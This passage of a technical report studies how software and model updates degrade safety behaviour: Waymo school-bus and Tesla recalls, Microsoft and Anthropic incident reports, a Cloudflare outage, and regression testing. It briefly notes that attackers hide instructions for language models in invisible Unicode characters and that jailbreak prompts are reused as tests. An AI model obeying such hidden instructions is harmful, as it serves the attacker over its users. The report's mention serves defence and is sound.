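The taxis drove past school buses because a change in how the software makes predictions interacted with an existing rule. Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. If the software determines that a taxi is in the way of one, the taxi may move on. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. It then sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the taxi drove past. According to Waymo, the behavior "only manifested" with this release.

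| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo releases the new software |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives it |
| September 22 | First known failure: a taxi slows to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drives on |
| September 25 | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send out a repair ahead of its normal release schedule |
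| November 5 to 17 | The fleet receives the repair in stages |
| November 14 | Last of the 12 citations |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |

This case belongs under (c), because Waymo reports a change to a component and no change to the sensors. It also resembles (b), because the old rule stayed the same but received new predictions. Similarly, in Cao and colleagues' experiment, a new camera detector caused errors in a fusion model that nobody had retrained. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method was a retrained model, a different model or ordinary code.

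The repair reordered the priorities so that staying put for a school bus now outranks getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo does not mention reversing the change to the predictions. A better prediction method may well have improved driving elsewhere, and correcting the rule instead would keep any such benefit. The repair also included other improvements to behavior around school buses, so a later drop in violations would not show which change caused it.

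The failure would also be easy to miss in testing, because the taxi detected the bus and correctly stopped for it before making its error. It would have passed a test that ended once it had stopped.

### Whether the old software did better

Waymo's account is good evidence of a regression because the company had access to its own driving records and named the release responsible. Its engineers found the defect while investigating "increased rates" of taxis passing buses with the stop arm out, which suggests that the earlier software had occasionally done this too.

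The incident that first drew NHTSA's attention may have had a different cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a taxi in Atlanta that approached a bus from a side street on September 22, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while students were getting off. In NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo says that the bus was blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign were not visible to the taxi. If so, the older software might have done the same. The first failure in Waymo's chronology was also on September 22, but that taxi only slowed down, so these may have been two separate events.

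NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and had passed 100 million miles in July. That is a reasonable guess, but not evidence that the older software passed buses as often as the new version did.

The school district in Austin, Texas, has a more direct record from bus cameras, which have filmed vehicles passing illegally since 2024. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. This period began a day before the release and about a month before most taxis had it. If several violations happened in the first few weeks, the release cannot explain all of them. Waymo links only 12 citations to the defect, and the filing does not account for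 the rest of the district's violations.

Some of these incidents may have been a different kind of failure. A district official told Ekbatani (2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that some taxis did not stop at all before approaching the bus. Waymo's defect could also affect a taxi that was still slowing down, so this description alone does not establish the cause.

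A fair comparison would divide the number of violations by the number of stopped buses the taxis met, separately for each software version. A larger fleet would otherwise produce more violations even if the software had not changed. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo for much of the necessary data:

- the software version in use at each incident
- every related design change since March 2020, with the versions before and after it
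- the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus

The last figure is for each vehicle, so Waymo would still have to group the encounters by software version to calculate separate failure rates for the old and new software.

### Violations during and after the repair

Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on November 5 that it had updated its software to improve behavior around school buses. The district replied on November 20, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), that five violations had happened since Waymo's letter. In one, a taxi drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working as intended and asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school.

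Those five violations are weak evidence that the repair failed. The fleet received it between November 5 and November 17, and the last violation on the district's list was on November 14, so some or all of the five taxis may still have been running the old software. NewsNation reports seven further violations rather than five, with the last also on November 14. It may have counted from a different date.

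On November 24, the director of NHTSA's defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had made a suitable repair and, if so, whether it would file a recall. Her email (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) came a week after the repair had reached every taxi and eight days before Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. When a company owns its whole fleet and can update it remotely, the public record of a regression may therefore begin only after the repair.

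Later incidents are better evidence of whether the repair worked. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes a video from December 1, two weeks after the repair was complete. In the video, a taxi passes a school bus as students are boarding, after the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that the district's total had reached 20 by then.

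In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The official told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total, although Education Week (2026) gives 23. Four or five of Austin's violations therefore came after the repair was complete.

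Waymo said in December that the November updates had made its taxis better than human drivers at handling stopped buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. Human drivers set a low standard, since the Austin cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But beating them doesn't rule out a regression. A taxi that passed one stopped bus in 10,000 before an update and one in 1,000 afterwards might still do better than people, even though its failure rate had risen tenfold.

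### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, is also looking into the Austin incidents. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on January 12, 2026, almost two months after the repair.

The taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a human remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The taxi drove on, and five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. There was no crash.

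In this incident, the software drove on because a human assistant had given it wrong information, whereas in the defect that Waymo recalled, it drove on to get out of the way of a priority vehicle. The incident is therefore poor evidence that the November repair had failed, and no evidence that a model had lost an ability. It does show that the repair did not cover every way a taxi could pass a stopped bus. To reproduce this failure in a test, engineers would have to include the assistant's answer along with the recorded sensor data.

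The preliminary report does not establish the cause of the other incidents, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of them.

### NHTSA's query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA's opening document states that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. The agency will also assess what caused these later incidents. It has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

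*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters article in Claims Journal, reports that most of the incidents happened after the repair, along with 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. But all 19 Austin violations had happened by November 14, before the repair, and Austin had only four or five more after it. NHTSA must therefore have counted incidents from other places or later months, or left out many of the early ones. NHTSA's document lists eight citations from the Austin district, and Bot Mutiny could not explain why this number differs from Reuters' 19.

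The failure rate may have fallen even if most incidents came after the repair. About nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the faulty release and the end of the repair, and about 50 more passed before the query. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, for example, 60% would have come after the repair, even though the rate had dropped from 2.2 a week to 0.6. School holidays and changes in fleet size would further complicate the comparison.

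Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements," had received no citations since March, and would answer NHTSA's questions (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Eight months without a citation is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time. Citations also miss some failures. Waymo found the first failure in its own chronology by monitoring its fleet, and that failure did not lead to a citation.

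If the repair did fall short, at least three explanations are possible. The old rule may still override the stop in some situations, or the taxis may be passing buses for unrelated reasons, as on January 12. Alternatively, the November repair may have worked until a later release undid it, which would be a second regression. Knowing the software version at each incident would help distinguish these explanations.

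### A broken link between two chips in Tesla's cars

Tesla's recall of 11,728 cars in 2021 has a much clearer cause. The recall coincided with the rise in complaints about unexpected braking, but it concerned a single release that was in use for only about two days. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes the events almost hour by hour.

Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, Tesla sent release 2021.36.5.2 to a limited group of owners testing an early version of its Full Self-Driving software. Each car's computer had two chips, one of which slept in certain parking modes to save power. When the car woke up, the new release could break communication between the chips. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less consistently than they should have. This could produce negative speeds for nearby vehicles, presumably as if they were moving backward.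 The car responded with false collision warnings or emergency braking.

Owners began to report the fault the next morning. Within hours, Tesla canceled the release for cars that had not yet installed it. On cars that already had it, Tesla turned off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both. By that evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a fix. They tested the fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday, October 25. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries from it.

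Tesla's filing contains stronger evidence of cause than Waymo's. Tesla could trigger the fault with the faulty release but not with the corrected one, which repaired the link between the chips. Tesla's return to an earlier version also implies that it trusted that version, although the filing does not give the version number or any test results for it.

The case belongs under (c). Tesla reports a change only to the software that connects the chips, not to the cameras or the networks' weights. The case is still relevant to retrained models because it shows that a network can lose a behavior on the road when the network itself has not changed. Running the same weights on recorded video on an office computer would probably not have revealed the fault, which depended on the car having just woken up.

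The limited release kept the number of affected cars down and gave the software to drivers who could notice the problem. False emergency braking is hard to overlook, especially as the car also sounds a chime and displays a warning. If the same fault had caused the cars to miss hazards, far fewer owners might have noticed anything before a crash. Tesla's emergency measure also had a drawback, because cars with emergency braking switched off temporarily lost a safety function.

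### A detection network that did not run

A later Tesla recall involved this quieter kind of failure. Tesla cars have side-facing cameras in the pillars between the front and rear doors, and a neural network checks whether anything is blocking their view. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* explains that, from release 2023.32.4, the software ran this network on the pillar cameras only if the driver had turned on Full Self-Driving. When a pillar camera was blocked, drivers using Autosteer, Tesla's simpler steering assistance, therefore got no warning, and the system still allowed lane changes that international vehicle rules require it to prevent.

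The network may have worked perfectly whenever it ran. The missing step was the instruction to run it, so testing its accuracy on images of blocked cameras would not have revealed the fault. To find it, engineers would have had to cover a camera, drive with Autosteer and check for the warning, then repeat the test with Full Self-Driving turned on.

Tesla corrected the schedule in release 2024.26.7. Judging by the version numbers, the fault lasted most of a year, compared with two days for the false braking. A driver would notice the fault only when something blocked a pillar camera and no warning appeared.

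The case belongs under (c) because Tesla describes a change in scheduling but none to the network or its input. Whether it was a regression is less certain. The recall starts with release 2023.32.4, which suggests that earlier releases ran the network properly, but Tesla does not confirm this. The affected cars all have version 4.0 of Tesla's driving computer, so that release might instead have been the first to offer the function on that hardware. Tesla's notice is a page for owners, not a Part 573 report, and has no chronology that could settle the question.

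Tesla considers the safety risk small because its cameras' fields of view overlap, so the software can use the other cameras to check a lane change. This is plausible if only the pillar camera is blocked. Dirt or bad weather could impair several cameras at once, though Tesla states that its other checks for blocked cameras kept working.

### Recalls over abilities that may never have existed

Several of Waymo's other recalls resemble the school bus case but provide no good evidence of a regression. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads. On April 20, 2026, an empty taxi on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and all software since March 17, 2022. Waymo's recalls over construction zones and over chains and gates start from the same date, so it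 probably marks the start of the fifth-generation driverless system rather than the first failure.

This recall covers both the fifth and the sixth generation of Waymo's system, which have different cameras, radar and lidar. Since Waymo lists the same defect for both, the filing gives no reason to think that the change of sensors caused it. The taxi had also detected the water, so the problem lay in how the system responded. As a first measure, Waymo kept its taxis away from roads and weather conditions with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the report in May.

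The construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's taxis drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. A fault in a recent release could explain several incidents in a day, but so could a single construction site that the software misread, because taxis with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. Waymo says the taxis failed to recognize the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It does not name a release that introduced the problem.

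In an older recall, the newer software improved the vehicles' behavior. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles with software from before November 7, 2024, some of which had collided with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's first letter listed seven such collisions and Waymo later reported nine more, the earliest of the 16 in December 2022. Waymo had already been working on the problem and writes that the November release made these collisions much less likely.

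| Recall | Software covered | Evidence that an earlier version did better | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | August 20 release until November 5 release, 2025 | Waymo ties the behavior to the August release | (c) |
| Tesla, false braking | Release 2021.36.5.2 only | Tesla returned some cars to an earlier version | (c) |
| Tesla, blocked cameras | From release 2023.32.4 until the repair | Only the starting release | (c) |
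| Waymo, flooded roads | Everything since March 2022 | None | None |
| Waymo, construction zones | Everything since March 2022 | None | None |
| Waymo, chains and gates | Everything before November 7, 2024 | None; the later version did better | None |

The last three have no label because the filings describe no change that made the behavior worse. None of the six documents names a specific earlier version and shows that it handled the same situations correctly. Neither company mentions retraining a model after a change of sensors, so these recalls are not direct evidence of kind (a). The first three do show that a software release can make safety behavior worse in cars already on the road, even when the sensors stay the same.

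In November 2026, California barred Waymo's taxis from its freeways after three of them had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, according to The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. Days later, Waymo announced two new recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The fleet had received the earlier construction-zone repair by June 29. The new incidents would count as a regression only if the June software could handle those zones and a later release could not, and the June repair may never have covered them. Waymo could find out by running the June version and the current one on recordings of the same closures.

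## Incident reports from operators of AI and machine-learning services

Most failures of online AI services never lead to a public filing like the Part 573 report. The company running the service decides whether to publish an account, and when it does, it often explains the technical cause in more detail than a carmaker would. A few companies have also published surveys of many incidents, which give some idea of how often the model itself is the problem.

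### What surveys of outages count

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviews 96 failures in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Sixty of them had causes outside machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production*, a set of slides by their colleague McGlohon (2021), lists typical causes such as a badly validated release, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. The slides classify 30% of failures as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems, which spread work over many computers.

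An engineer who sees a model suddenly get worse therefore has good reason to check the surrounding software before the weights. But the review covers only events that someone recognized as outages. McGlohon describes how, without safeguards, a bad model goes into service, its predictions get worse and users eventually lose trust. Operators may never record such a decline as an outage. Underwood (2021) adds in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often the first to notice a problem.

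*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents in Microsoft's AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Of the severe incidents, 49.8% involved slow or failing service, 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% invalid output. The invalid output incidents were either poor answers (10.7% of severe incidents) or faulty content filters (3.8%), which let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

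The survey traces these incidents to infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customers' mistakes (14.1%) and operators' mistakes (12.7%). It has no category for a retrained model that lost a behavior, so it cannot show how common such losses are. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Part of the gap may be because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But Chen and colleagues also note that users often find the invalid outputs.

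One repair in the survey changed the input pipeline. Some Unicode characters are invisible on screen but readable by a language model, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. Microsoft's engineers removed a range of these characters from every request. The flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales also use characters in that range, and without them all three become a plain black flag. Few users would notice, but the model can no longer tell the three flags apart.

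Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified all 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft platform between April and June 2025.

| Cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the program that runs the model) | 94 | 60% |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% |
| Operations, such as faulty alerts | 6 | 4% |

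Automatic monitoring caught 115 of the 156 incidents (74%) before customers reported them. All 156 came with an HTTP error code, the number a server returns when a request fails, but a model that has lost a behavior normally returns a fluent answer with no error code. The 74% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often monitoring would catch a regression. Only about five of the incidents involved invalid output caused by a wrong configuration.

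### How engineers test new versions

Interviews give a better picture of what engineers check before a release. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who maintain machine-learning systems. Ten described staged releases, and ten said they add failures from live use to their test sets. Many retrain models automatically on a schedule, but a person usually approves each stage of the release.

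Teams often promoted a change only if it improved a product metric, such as the share of users who click on a result. Such an average can hide losses in rare cases at every stage. In monitoring after release, one engineer estimated that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and others said colleagues silenced alerts because there were so many.

Teams that build products on other companies' language models have less control. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom reach a model over the internet and cannot inspect its weights. The practitioners often collected evidence that answers were bad but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the search component or the model was responsible. The paper also cites a Microsoft study in which only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

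### Three server faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three separate faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality output more often than it should have.

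Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, describes a fault that affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and got worse from August 29. The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers was 0.8% at first and 16% at its peak. A second fault affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and two other models from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic was still reporting only two faults on September 9, but its full report eight days later described three.

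The low initial share helps explain why the problem was hard to see. Suppose that a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a good answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate of good answers would fall by 0.16 points, which is easily lost in ordinary variation. With 16% misrouted, it would fall by 3.2 points. But a user whose request was misrouted would have had the full 20-point disadvantage from the first day.

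Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the company's evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a wrong character into a program and then corrects it still passes a test of the finished program, even though the user saw the mistake. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that the complaints at first looked like normal variation in performance, and that Anthropic runs its models on three hardware platforms. A test on one platform can miss a fault that exists only on another.

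These cases belong under (c). Anthropic attributes the problems to infrastructure alone and fixed them without retraining the models. The company says detailed user reports helped it identify and isolate the faults.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming assistant. The company's April 23, 2026 report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

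| Change | In effect | What users saw | What tests showed before release | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Less intelligent answers | Slightly lower quality, much faster | (c) |
| Old reasoning deleted after a break | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | No problem | (b) |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to 20 | Worse code | No regressions | (b) |

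The first change was a deliberate tradeoff. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Its tests had correctly shown a small loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Users could switch back to high, and Anthropic added several reminders, but most stayed on medium.

The second change was meant to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that it can see why it edited a file or used a tool. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. The model's weights were unchanged, but the conversation it received no longer included the reasons for its earlier actions.

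The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and employees' own use of the product. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour could never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

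The third change was to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's messages. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write more than Opus 4.6, so Anthropic added a line limiting text between tool uses to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the new prompt with Opus 4.7.

After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so an adjustment made for the new model had also harmed the old one. Although Opus 4.7 arrived at the same time, the comparison belongs under (b) because the engineers held each model fixed and changed only its prompt. The drop could have been measured before the release, but not with the evaluations that Anthropic ran.

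Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. It again credits users, particularly those who posted specific, reproducible examples.

### Loud and silent failures at Cloudflare

An outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, shows how one bad input can cause both obvious and hidden failures. A machine-learning model at Cloudflare gives every request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it. Website owners can use the score to block bots. The model considers traits listed in a feature file, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes to keep up with new kinds of bots.

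On November 18, 2025, an engineer's change to database permissions made the query behind the model's feature file return duplicate rows. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the model normally used about 60 features and that the software reserved memory for at most 200. The duplicates pushed the new file over that limit. Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that handles incoming requests, and the old and new versions reacted differently.

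| System | Effect | Error shown? |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | Requests failed | Yes |
| Old proxy | Every request received a bot score of zero | No |
| Login service | Most users could not log in | Yes |
| Email filter | Less accurate spam detection for a time | Not reported |

The old proxy gave real visitors a score of zero, which marks a request as automated, so websites that blocked bots turned many of them away. Websites that did not use the score were unaffected. The old proxy was still running and returning a valid number, so a check that tested only whether it was responding would have passed.

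The visible failure was easy to detect. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later. Finding the cause took much longer. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so each rebuild could produce a good or a bad file. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which made engineers suspect an attack. They restored an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

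During the outage, Cloudflare's engineers also moved two internal services back to the older proxy. It turned out to have the same fault, but the effects were less severe, and the two services produced fewer errors after the move. For a safety function, however, a wrong answer that looks normal can be worse than no answer. If Cloudflare had been running only the older proxy, the errors that raised the alarm would not have appeared, and the company might have learned of the fault from website owners whose visitors could not get in.

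The case belongs under (b), since Cloudflare describes a change to the model's input and no retraining. It is an extreme example because all scores became identical, which a simple check on the spread of scores would have revealed at once. A feature with slightly wrong values would shift some scores a little and be much harder to notice. The bad file reached the whole network within minutes. Cloudflare later built a system that can release such data files in stages and restore the old version automatically.

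### Length limits after Claude Opus 4.7's new tokenizer

The new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest public example of an input change in a widely used language model. Anthropic says the same text can take up to 35% more tokens than before. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, built a tool to compare the two tokenizers and measured a 46% increase on one long system prompt.

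Many programs that use language models set limits in tokens. Suppose a program keeps the latest 100,000 tokens of a conversation and drops anything older. If the same text now takes 35% more tokens, the program keeps only as much text as about 74,000 tokens held before. A user who mentioned a nut allergy near the beginning may get a recipe with nuts because the model no longer receives that message, even if the model is as good as before at taking allergies into account.

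Token limits can also cut answers off. An answer that used to take 800 tokens may take 1,080 with the new tokenizer, which exceeds a limit of 1,000. A person may still understand the incomplete answer, but a program that expects a complete record may be unable to read it. The model's wordiness makes cutoffs more likely. The length limits in Claude Code's system prompt, however, were in words, so the new tokenizer did not change their meaning.

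A token budget, which caps how much a model may read and write during a task, can run out earlier for the same reason. If the model then stops before running the final tests on its code, that is a behavioral regression. Because Anthropic kept the price per token the same, a given text may also cost up to 35% more to process, but a higher bill is not a behavioral regression, since the model can still do everything it did before. Total costs need not rise, as Anthropic found that token usage improved at every effort level on an internal coding evaluation. It advises customers to measure the difference on their own traffic.

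The update belongs under (a) because both the tokenizer and the model changed, but no public measurement connects a lost behavior to the tokenizer. TokSuite's experiments suggest looking first at misspelled words, technical notation and languages other than English. The calculations above show how customers' software could lose information, but they don't show that this has happened.

Anthropic does report that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally, which can disrupt existing products because prompts written for earlier models sometimes produce unexpected results. For example, if a shop's prompt tells the model to discuss only orders, an older model might still give a customer a safety warning about a product, while a more literal one might decline. The shop would lose a useful behavior that its prompt never asked for, even though the model had become better at following instructions.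 Anthropic does not link this change to the tokenizer.

### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

Anthropic controls both its models and their tokenizers. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model on their own servers, and each has to set up the right tokenizer and chat template. A mistake in that setup would be a case of (b) and might cause no error message, as with the mismatched templates that Hugging Face warned about.

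The surveys don't show how often this happens. The platform that Ranganathan and colleagues studied serves open models such as Llama 2, but their categories don't separate tokenizer or template mistakes from other configuration errors. The closest category is invalid output, which has about five incidents and includes encoding and decoding errors. A template mistake that only made refusals less reliable would probably not have appeared in their data.

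### Which failures become public

Published incidents are not a random sample. Both of Anthropic's reports followed weeks of complaints, and the second came nine days after *Fortune* covered the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). In the first report, the company wrote that it does not typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, which Willison quoted while praising the report. When critics accused Anthropic of lacking transparency in 2026, it told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes of the Claude Code problems. That may well be true of those three changes, but the statement doesn't cover problems that drew no complaints.

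Incident reports that start from user complaints are more likely to cover failures that many people notice. A regression on a rare kind of input affects few users, and they may not know that the old version did better. Someone who asks a medical question in Farsi once a year, for example, has little to compare the answer with. Users also sometimes report a decline when they have seen only normal variation.

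Companies can also explain a failure caused by a faulty server setting or prompt much more easily than a behavior lost in retraining. An engineer can reverse the setting or prompt, see the old behavior return and name the cause with confidence. A behavior lost in retraining may have no single cause, and the company will seldom withdraw a new model that is better on average. The company is more likely to mention the loss in a release announcement, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7's advice on controlled substances, than to publish an incident report.

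The surveys have a similar bias. Both Microsoft studies concentrate on severe incidents, and Chen and colleagues examined causes only where engineers had recorded a detailed explanation. They also withhold the number of incidents, and Ranganathan and colleagues cannot share their raw data. The scarcity of cases under (a) in these sources is therefore weak evidence that such regressions are rare. To estimate their frequency, an operator would have to rerun old test cases after every retraining and publish the negative flips, including those no user had reported.

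## Building a regression suite and keeping it valid when the input changes

An operator needs a regression suite, a fixed set of tests to rerun after every retraining, to find behavior that the new version has lost. The suite can find losses only in the situations it covers. When the sensor or input format changes, the suite also needs repair, because its tests were recorded in the old format and the new version takes a different one.

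### What goes into a suite

Past failures are the easiest tests to collect. After a bad answer or a near miss, engineers save the input and rerun it on every later version. OpenAI, for example, checked that its language model GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) found in earlier testing periods. But developers have usually trained the new version against these failures, so it may pass the saved prompt and still fail a variation of it. That is a good reason to run new automated attacks as well, as OpenAI did.

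A suite built only from past failures doesn't test behaviors that have always worked. If the old version stopped for every school bus, the suite won't test whether the new version does. Developers also have to save rare situations that the old version handled well.

Named slices can reveal a decline that one or two tests would miss, but only in situations someone thought to name. A slice of stopped school buses also needs similar but harmless cases, such as parked buses with their lights off.

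Some tests need no stored answer, only a rule that must always hold. For example, a car must not drive past an extended stop arm, and a language model that refuses a request should still refuse it when a typo is added. In property-based testing, a program generates many random inputs and checks the rule on each one. *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems* (Berglund, Grube and colleagues, 2023) reports that Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops software for autonomous driving, already does this in some places. The paper recommends property-based testing to supplement other tests, not replace them.

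Rules usually stay valid when the camera changes because they don't depend on any particular image. But a rule such as "Do not move while the software detects a stop arm" can't be broken if the new version no longer detects stop arms. The test therefore has to take the arm's position from a simulator or a human label, not from the model under test. A car that never moves would also satisfy the rule, so the suite also needs to check that the car makes normal progress.

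Whole-system scenarios run everything from the sensor data to the brakes. They can catch a mismatch between a model and the software that uses its output, such as the one behind Waymo's school bus recall, if the scenario continues after the car has stopped. Their disadvantage is that any component can cause a failure. At Zenseact, one team's change to its own feature broke another team's test.

### Which tests to rerun

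Even a small update can require many tests. Madala and Do give the example of a model that reads traffic signs in *The Need for Location-based Machine Learning Models for Level 5 Automated Vehicles*. If developers retrain the model to recognize one new sign, they should check before release that it still recognizes the earlier signs well enough and works with the car's hardware and software. They should also check a second model, which uses the sign readings to detect whether a vehicle is going the wrong way.

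Madala and Do base this list on two safety standards for cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a chip that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction, for example when a model makes a wrong prediction because of gaps in its training data. Most regressions from retraining would fall under ISO 21448, since the new model runs as its developers built it.

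To reduce testing, Madala and Do propose a separate model for each region. If a model fails in Minnesota's snow, the company can retrain and retest it without touching the one in Phoenix. This would also confine any new regression to one region. However, a model trained only on local data would have fewer rare cases to learn from, and the company would have to maintain several test suites. There is also little evidence that regions differ enough to justify separate models. Madala and Do looked at 100 images from two public datasets and found one regional condition, a sheltered sidewalk where a detector missed the pedestrians.

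### How tests go stale at Zenseact

Berglund and colleagues' study is useful because it follows real tests through repeated retraining. They interviewed nine employees from five teams for about an hour each. They also examined eight tests and their change histories, along with six internal discussions about test failures.

At Zenseact, machine-learning teams train the models, and separate feature teams build functions such as emergency braking on top of them. A retrained model often broke the feature teams' tests. For example, a test might require the car to brake exactly 20 seconds into a scenario, and fail because the new model detected the obstacle slightly earlier. The car might still stop safely, so someone had to work out whether the failure was caused by a fault or an outdated test. At first, the machine-learning teams did not always know whom to ask.

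Most tests allowed some variation, called a tolerance. The table lists how often engineers changed each test and how many of those changes adjusted the tolerance. An intervention request is a signal for the car to act, for example by braking.

| What the test checks | Age | Changes | Changes to tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of intervention requests (T1) | 9 months | 14 | 13 |
| Number of intervention requests (T2) | 9 months | 6 | 5 |
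| Number of intervention requests (T5) | 15 months | 4 | 3 |
| Time of the first request (T3) | 6 months | 10 | 7 |
| Two older tests, later merged into T3 | 15 and 8 months | 14 and 7 | 10 and 3 |
| Braking distance within a measured range (T4) | 5 months | 1 | 0 |
| Whether there is any request (T6) | 11 months | 10 | No tolerance |

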